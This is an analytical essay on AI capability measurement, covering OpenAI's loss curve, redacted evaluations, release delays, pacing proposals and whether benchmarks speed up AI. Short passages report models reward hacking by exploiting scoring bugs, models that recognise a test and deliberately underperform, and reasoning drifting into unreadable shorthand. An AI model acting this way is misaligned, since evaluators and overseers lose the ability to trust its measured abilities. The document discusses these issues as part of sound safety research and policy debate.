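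These losses can be converted to probabilities. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, e^(−loss) is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens that actually come next. It rises from 37% at a loss of 0.99 to 47% at 0.76 and about 50% at 0.70.

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. This extrapolation is crude because the steeper line covers less than a year and only some of the 13 models.

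Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, treats the record as rare confirmation from inside a closed company that better pretraining still produces gains. Outsiders had not been able to establish this for themselves.

The curve's exact shape is in some doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models divide text into tokens. If a new model divides the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even though the model is no worse. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact, and OpenAI admits that its held-out set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the recent fall.

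### What rivals could learn

A rival that can estimate its own loss on similar code can use OpenAI's record to judge roughly how far ahead OpenAI is. The record also shows that large gains in pretraining are still possible, which may matter more. A company that thinks those gains are over will invest elsewhere, and the record gives it a reason to reconsider. But a loss curve doesn't show how OpenAI achieved the gains, so the rival still has to find its own method.

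Some of the data METR saw would probably help a rival more. If a competitor knew how Anthropic divided its computing power between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and how much improvement it got from each, it could skip some expensive experiments. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is convincing for data like this, but less so for overall trends, from which a rival could learn little about what to do.

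Anthropic's later behaviour fits this distinction. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy and suspects, without inside information, that the unredacted assessment contains Anthropic's loss figures. On 4 December, a month after METR's assessment appeared, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. If Calvin is right, either those figures were never very sensitive or Anthropic decided that answering OpenAI mattered more than keeping them secret.

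A new model's benchmark scores are of little use to rivals once the model is on sale, because they can test it themselves. Information about how a company trained the model can help them for much longer. A short delay before publication may therefore be enough to keep scores secret while they are useful, but training methods would need a longer one.

No one has measured how much time a rival saves by seeing either kind of data. The companies could estimate it by checking whether their own plans changed after a competitor's disclosure, but they have little reason to publish their estimates.

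### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from general use, citing a leap in its ability to hack. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that Mythos was a real advance in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. But it was unclear how much better Mythos was at finding flaws in practice.

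Outsiders would have struggled to settle this. A fair comparison would give Mythos and an older model the same code and budget, then count the genuine flaws each found. While access was restricted, only Anthropic and the organisations it had chosen could make this comparison. Without it, a long list of flaws found by Mythos is poor evidence, since the older model might have found many of them with the same budget.

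On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Outside researchers could then run their own tests, but Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Anyone testing Fable 5's hacking skills could measure the weaker model by mistake.

The restriction gave defenders about two months to fix flaws before a similar model became widely available. It probably did less to slow development, because rivals knew from the announcement that such a model was possible, and Anthropic could keep using Mythos in its own research.

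### Government access before release

A US executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release.

It is unclear how voluntary this is. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that this amounts to a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to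 Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

Early access lets officials prepare for a model before the public can use it. If they keep their results secret, rivals and outside researchers don't learn anything sooner. The 30 days also count back from release, but a company can start using a model internally as soon as it works. If it does so for three months before release, the government first sees the model after about two months of internal use.

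*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposes rules that would apply earlier. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would also have to admit "embedded evaluators", independent staff with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Embedding evaluators could almost eliminate the delay before outside testing, though METR's experience shows that access to evidence doesn't include the right to publish it.

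### Deliberate delays

Other delays are meant to slow development itself. AI systems now do part of the research at leading companies, so a better model speeds up work on the next one. Amodei proposes a law requiring companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to develop its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for its own capabilities research as an experiment.

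The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled both versions. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median delay to two milestones.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

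The later milestone moves further, probably because more rounds of improvement come before it and each one starts late. The forecasts assume favorable conditions for the policy. The longer version assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, and the 14-day version assumes that the policy stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland also stresses that the results are medians of wide distributions.

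Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. He adds that no incident prompted the decision.

Lifland reports that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the project's model, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during those six weeks. Any better training method Anthropic finds in that time can go into the January run, which should then produce a stronger model than the November run would have.

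Amodei nevertheless calls six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both assessments can be right, because a company can lose sales when a model is late even if its research has hardly slowed.

Lifland's group wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an international agreement, and considers Anthropic's measures far too weak. Its finding about the pretraining delay doesn't depend on these policy views, but it does depend on the model's assumption about how quickly continued research makes up for lost training time.

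OpenAI has also announced a pause. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote on 30 November that the company had stopped training and evaluating its top models in September, and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Their essay names no outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), so the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account.

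### Using capability measures to set a pace

A waiting period for "significantly" more capable models requires a way to decide which models qualify. Pachocki proposes using loss, along with other measurements. Companies would adopt common limits and promise not to cross each one until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring their models' behaviour.

Kaplan supports the idea of shared measures but warns that limiting loss has drawbacks, including that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief gives his example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. A limit on loss would have treated them the same. It would also have missed most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because their losses differ little.

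Such a limit could even make development more dangerous. Kaplan expects companies limited in pretraining to do more reinforcement learning instead, which he thinks may be riskier.

OpenAI and Anthropic each calculate loss on their own code, so their results aren't comparable. They could switch to a shared set of text, but it would have to stay out of every company's training data, and an independent organisation would probably have to hold it. Companies are usually tempted to inflate their scores, but a company near a limit would want its model to look weak, and if it chose the test itself, it could pick code that was harder to predict. Kaplan's post raises the possibility of checks by embedded evaluators, which OpenAI's essays don't mention.

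No one knows where the limits should be, either. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI can now say that breakthroughs in mathematics began at a loss of about 0.76, but it learned this by building the model.

Benchmarks measure the finished model, including the effects of reinforcement learning, but they saturate. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a top time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she considered this much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, so if companies had agreed to stop at 24 hours, METR could not have told them whether the model was over the limit. A test used to check such a limit needs many tasks harder than the limit, and those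 are the most expensive to make.

Whether a speed limit took effect could also depend on the choice of benchmark. Epoch AI suggests that the WeirdML index may have shown no acceleration because developers hadn't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at that kind of task. A regulator watching only that index would have seen no reason to slow development.

Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define what such a limit should cover. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects to avoid it, and that experts can apply without much disagreement. Safety work would be exempt, but in doubtful cases they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than exempt real capabilities research.

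Kaplan's figures suggest that limiting only the size of individual training runs would be a mistake. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. Better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capability, but researchers need computing power to find them, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A limit on a company's total research computing would therefore restrict both the training runs and the search for better algorithms. It would not need a benchmark, but inspectors would have to see what the company's computers were working on, which is among the information companies most want to keep from rivals.

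## The argument that measuring capabilities speeds them up

Many people build AI benchmarks because they think advanced AI could be catastrophic and want governments and the public to have warning. Some of their colleagues object that a good benchmark may make the danger arrive sooner. METR has faced this objection since 2023, when it was still a team called ARC Evals.

The objection has four premises:

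1. Good tests help developers improve their systems or raise money.
2. Without the tests, the same gains would have come later.
3. It is harmful for AI to become more capable sooner.
4. What people learn from the tests does too little good to make up for that harm.

The argument needs all four claims. If companies would have made the same gains at the same time anyway, it doesn't matter whether earlier gains are harmful. Someone who wants faster progress can accept the first two claims and welcome the result.

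### Do tests help developers or attract money?

Hill-climbing is impossible without a score, and the logo designers Gross studied improved more often when they could see their ratings.

Investors pay attention to tests too. In January 2026, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia cited METR's data and named the performance of AI agents on long tasks as the one exponential curve to bet on. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls METR's time horizon measure a bellwether of AI progress, though he thinks its design isn't good enough for that role.

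A critic who had helped write one of METR's tasks compared the graph to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies came to treat the law as a schedule, and each invested enough to keep up because it expected its rivals to. METR's graph could become a schedule for AI in the same way.

The Sequoia article shows that investors read the graph, but not that they would have invested less without it. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that companies can't easily plan for the next doubling of the time horizon as chipmakers planned for the next generation of chips. If the graph were mainly driving investment, the employee added, companies would be asking METR how to build better agents, and customers would be choosing models by time horizon. Someone at an AI company said that it did care about long tasks and AI research,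 but that METR's benchmark had nothing to do with it. (Neither is a neutral witness.)

The dates of METR's time-horizon graph allow a rough check on whether it sped up development. According to METR's David Rein in AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode, METR drew the first version in December 2024, and that year's models already showed a doubling time of about four months. METR published the graph in March 2025, and the time horizon still doubles about every 16 weeks. The graph may have had an effect, since growth might have slowed without it, but there is no sign of a large one.

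### Would the gains have come anyway?

Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation that METR grew out of, thinks developers would have found most insights from measuring capabilities anyway. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he gives the example of chain of thought, the practice of having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. Several people discovered it independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI staff had discussed it before they trained the model. He also points out that progress depends on chips, funding, trained researchers and customer demand, which limits how much any one insight can matter.

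Other researchers who worry about AI risk think this is complacent. They argue that few people work at the cutting edge, so an idea that seems obvious to those people may take years to spread. They say chain of thought stayed within a small circle of people around a text adventure game for a few years, and that this slowed progress. Christiano replies that it became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it. The dates alone can't settle the disagreement, because his explanation also predicts a delay.

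The same critics warn that if every researcher excuses a small acceleration, the effects will add up. This is true, but the benefits of the research add up as well.

They also argue that a small push early in exponential growth has large consequences later. This is misleading if what matters is when capabilities arrive. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months, and a new test leads someone to a method that raises it by 19%. Since 2^(1/4) is about 1.19, that is one month's growth. Every later milestone then arrives one month early, even though the difference between the time horizons with and without the method keeps growing.

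As with FrontierMath, a benchmark can save developers at most the time they would have needed to get equivalent information elsewhere. METR (2026) gives a reason to think that time is usually short. Developers can train on any task that a program can grade, and they already do so extensively. To write graded tasks that don't overstate real-world ability, METR would essentially have to make more realistic training environments than the companies have, which it says is hard. Most outside tests are therefore unlikely to give a large company much that it lacks, though an exceptionally realistic one might.

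### A day now and a day later

People who make the acceleration argument usually assume that developing AI capabilities earlier is worse, because safety research and regulation need time. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, writes in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that the organisation is "decidedly neutral" and that its staff are split on whether advancing AI will benefit society. Epoch AI will work on projects that speed up or slow down AI as long as their main purpose is public understanding.

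Sevilla has said that he personally favours slightly faster AI development, partly so that his parents and friends can benefit from it, though he feels nervous about this view. He has also acknowledged that FrontierMath plausibly speeds up AI, but he doesn't seem to think that speeding up AI makes a test a mistake.

Christiano thinks faster progress is harmful on balance, but less so than it appears, because faster progress now uses up improvements that would otherwise come later. He applies this to language model agents, which use a language model to carry out a task in many steps, often with tools such as a web browser. If companies neglect agents while they spend billions on larger models, cheap improvements to agents will remain unmade. When the companies finally invest in agents, they will make those improvements quickly, at a time when the models are more dangerous.

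He guesses that if better agents speed up AI by one day now, half a day of that is regained later, though he considers anything from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable. He also guesses that a later day is worth about twice as much as a day now, because researchers will be able to study dangerous behaviour directly and governments will take the problem more seriously.

If f is the number of days returned and v is the value of a later day, the net effect of gaining one day now is

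vf − 1.

The table shows the result for different guesses, measured in present days. A negative number is a loss.

| Days returned later | Later day worth 1 | Later day worth 2 | Later day worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +1.7 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 | −2.5 |

With Christiano's central guesses, the trade breaks even. It loses a full day if no time is recovered and gains 0.8 days if 0.9 days are recovered. None of these numbers comes from data.

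The last row covers a possibility Christiano mentions in a footnote, that acceleration now leads to more acceleration later. Speeding up every part of AI by a day must bring the end date forward by exactly a day, so the days returned must average zero across all kinds of progress. Christiano expects them to be positive in fields with little investment and negative in fields that already have a lot.

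Christiano's own reasoning makes trading time now for time later look worse today than it did in 2023. Agents barely worked then and had attracted little investment, whereas leading companies now compete to build them. Fewer easy improvements should therefore remain, so making them sooner should win back less time later. Some of the later days he considered more valuable have also arrived, and in 2023 he might have counted a day lost in late 2026 as two.

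### How agents turned out

Christiano had another reason to be relaxed about agents, which was that he expected them to be unusually safe. He pictured a system like AutoGPT, an early agent that broke a goal into steps. A language model would choose each step by predicting what a person would approve of, and people could read the whole process. Nobody would have to train the system towards a measurable goal, so it would have little reason to cheat. He thought agents might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared. (Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designer didn't intend.)

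Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed at the time. He expected developers to use reinforcement learning to train agents from start to finish on complicated tasks, and thought this would make the agents especially hard to understand and control. Christiano replied that such training would probably make only a marginal difference to how well agents worked, and offered to bet on related predictions.

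Habryka more accurately predicted how developers would train agents. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers is now a standard method. In June 2025, METR reported increasingly clear cases of leading models cheating on its tasks, for example by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. The best models at the time had time horizons of no more than about two hours, so serious reward hacking came well before agents could replace people at most work.

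Christiano was right that written reasoning would matter a lot. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that it was a good sign that developers were building smaller models that reason in text rather than larger ones that produce answers without readable reasoning. But she warned that rewarding a model only for right answers does nothing to keep its reasoning in readable English. She already saw odd shorthand and hard-to-follow sentences in the few samples of reasoning that OpenAI had published from its o1 model.

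This undermines the claim that faster progress on agents is good in itself. It doesn't affect Christiano's separate claim that people should know what agents can do, which he considered enough to justify publishing test results. If agents are more dangerous than he expected, warnings about them are more valuable.

### Weighing the benefits against the costs

Christiano guesses that sharing information about AI capabilities does 5 to 10 times as much good as it does harm by speeding up AI development. He argues that developers who underestimate their models will spend too little on security and other precautions, and that governments respond mainly to what AI can do. The people pushing hardest for progress already use the models every day, so they learn less from published tests than everyone else does.

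He thinks realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent. If the figure were 20%, his benefit-to-harm ratio of 5 to 10 would imply that the acceleration adds about 2 to 4%. The ratio isn't very robust. If he overestimated the benefit and underestimated the harm by a factor of three each, it would shrink ninefold, to between about 0.6 and 1.1.

The estimate also depends partly on the idea that time lost by speeding up now is regained later. Anyone who doubts this has reason to use a lower ratio.

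### Cotra's survey

In September 2023 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked others working on AI risk whether she should fund more capability tests. She worried about the "unilateralist's curse". When any one of several people can launch a project alone, the most optimistic may go ahead even though most of the others think it harmful.

She wrote to 47 people and 30 replied.

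| View of the proposed funding | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Their first reactions were less favourable, with only 16 liking the idea and 11 feeling torn. But even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour.

Cotra chose fairly senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI and had probably already thought about the question. She tried to include academics, policy specialists, company staff and people close to MIRI, a research institute known for its pessimism about AI. Asking this group was a reasonable way to find out whether informed colleagues wanted to stop her, but it doesn't show what AI researchers in general think, let alone the public.

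Cotra's email may also have influenced the answers, because it said she expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner but thought the benefits outweighed this. One of the 30 was Christiano, her husband. She excluded ARC Evals from the funding because of their marriage. She also asked respondents to ignore other possible uses of the money. Daniel Kokotajlo answered "positive" but thought there was about a 50% chance that she had something better to do with her time.

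The survey measured opinions about one funding programme. A respondent could expect the programme to speed up AI a lot and still vote for it, as Cotra did, so the result is weak evidence of how much tests speed up AI.

Nate Soares of MIRI answered "no idea". He agreed that people probably need to see what AI can do, but feared that tests would miss the real dangers and make everyone feel safer than they were. He also saw no workable plan for responding when a test showed a dangerous ability. He would have preferred to work on hard limits on AI capabilities, which tests might help to enforce.

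Habryka leaned positive, but said it depended on how much research into more capable agents the money would pay for. He thought funding a $5 million training run on many game environments would be bad, but that runs costing less than about $1 million were probably fine.

Open Philanthropy's final rules partly addressed the argument that measuring capabilities speeds them up. It refused to fund projects whose main aim was to design better agents, although it accepted that testing agents might improve them incidentally. It acknowledged the argument, judged that the benefits outweighed the risks, and gave out $25 million.

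### Who uses the results

The critic who compared METR's graph to Moore's law argues that the graph has mostly helped the wrong people, because investors and AI companies can act on it immediately while most of the public can't do much with it. The critic looked at prominent articles that cited the graph and found that they stressed safety no more than other writing on advanced AI did. The selection was informal and couldn't include private briefings to officials, where the graph may matter most.

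METR's employee replied that companies already believe AI may soon be able to improve itself and are openly trying to make this happen. The public mostly doesn't believe it, so the graph mainly shows outsiders what companies already think. This argument is persuasive about the leading companies but less so about investors, who were also outsiders.

There is some evidence that people other than investors use the results. METR says many developers have adopted safety policies based on an approach it prototyped, in which a company adds safeguards as its models reach measured levels of ability. METR's assessment of Anthropic, although heavily redacted, gave the public an independent check on one of those policies. In September 2026, METR testified to the US Senate about recent incidents with AI agents.

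Soares's doubt about what happens next is still reasonable. Recent proposals to limit the pace of development rely on measured capabilities, so people have more of a plan than in 2023, but they haven't agreed on limits. Rein told AXRP that a time horizon of about 40 hours would concern METR much more, since a company might then hand weeks of research to AI, but he added that METR doesn't really know where the danger begins. Its warnings are less useful without a known level that should trigger a response.

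Errors in the measure would also weaken the case for measuring capabilities more than the case against it, because an exaggerated trend can attract as much investment as an accurate one but gives governments worse information.

### Would keeping the test private help?

Hiding benchmark questions from developers mainly keeps the questions out of training data. This protection depends on the evaluator's security. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for accessing public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

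Developers can still learn what to work on from a private test. METR keeps many of its tasks private, but it has published a description of each task in HCAST, which supplies most of its tasks that take between a minute and 16 hours. *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of the longer tasks are security challenges and machine learning problems. A developer could generate similar tasks or pay a data company to produce them. Withholding the descriptions would make this harder, but outsiders would know less about what the time horizon measures.

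Developers can still learn from their scores when the questions are hidden. But METR usually tests models that are finished or nearly finished, so its results are too infrequent to guide daily research.

Acceleration through investment is the hardest kind to prevent, because investors need only the published result. Christiano expected most of the acceleration from published tests to come from increased interest and investment rather than better research. If he is right, hiding the test questions prevents only the less important causes of acceleration.

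An evaluator can instead make its results less useful for competition. One reader of Christiano's post suggested publishing only the best score on each task, without naming the model. ARC Evals replied that it already reported how many agents had completed each task, which also made models hard to compare. METR later chose not to colour its graph by company or publish a ranking. These choices give companies less reason to compete for first place, but investors can still see how fast the field is moving.

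METR could hide the trend as well, but then the public would lose the warning. A METR employee mentioned publishing less often, seeking less publicity or making a worse benchmark, but found none appealing in current conditions. Largely the same information might alarm a government and excite an investor, so secrecy can't prevent only one of these effects.

### Dangerous skills and profitable ones

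The acceleration argument is weaker for skills that companies don't want to sell. WMDP, for example, tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. A company that uses it will normally try to lower its model's score by removing the knowledge or training the model to refuse. Jonathan Uesato, who supported Cotra's programme, was even more confident about tests of dangerous abilities because they contribute less directly to general progress.

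These tests carry a different risk, since a malicious developer could use one as a target. A low score can also mislead. Barnes warns that a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, and that evaluators who can't see its reasoning might not notice. A company would then appear to have made its model safer, although the danger had only become harder to measure.

Some skills are both dangerous and profitable. A model that finds security flaws can help a company fix its software or help a criminal break in. Developers have good commercial reasons to improve this skill, so a better test could help them improve it faster as well as alert people to the danger.

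The conflict is sharpest for AI research. METR measures how well models do this research because AI that can do most of it might improve itself faster than people can respond. Developers want to improve the same ability because it would speed up their work. In one of METR's tasks, a model has to repair a neural network whose internal representation of words has been scrambled. Machine learning engineers need about eight hours to do reasonably well at this. A model that does well on many such tasks would be useful to a company that wants an automated researcher.

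The features that make a test convincing can also make it useful to developers. Open Philanthropy wanted tasks that resembled real work and had serious consequences, so that success would persuade sceptics. It also wanted scores to rise gradually as models improved, for example by giving partial credit. Gradual scores give early warning, but they also let developers see whether a small change to a model has helped.

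The best reply to this argument is that large AI companies need public tests least. Their staff do AI research every day, and each finished project can become a private test of whether a model could have done the same work. Outsiders don't have this supply of projects. A public test of AI research may therefore give governments a lot of information that the leading companies mostly already have.

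This is a reason to publish such results, but not necessarily the tasks. The tasks could still help smaller developers a lot, especially if they came with automatic grading. An evaluator could reduce this risk by testing finished models itself, keeping the graders private, reporting progress across the field, and not offering developers repeated runs.
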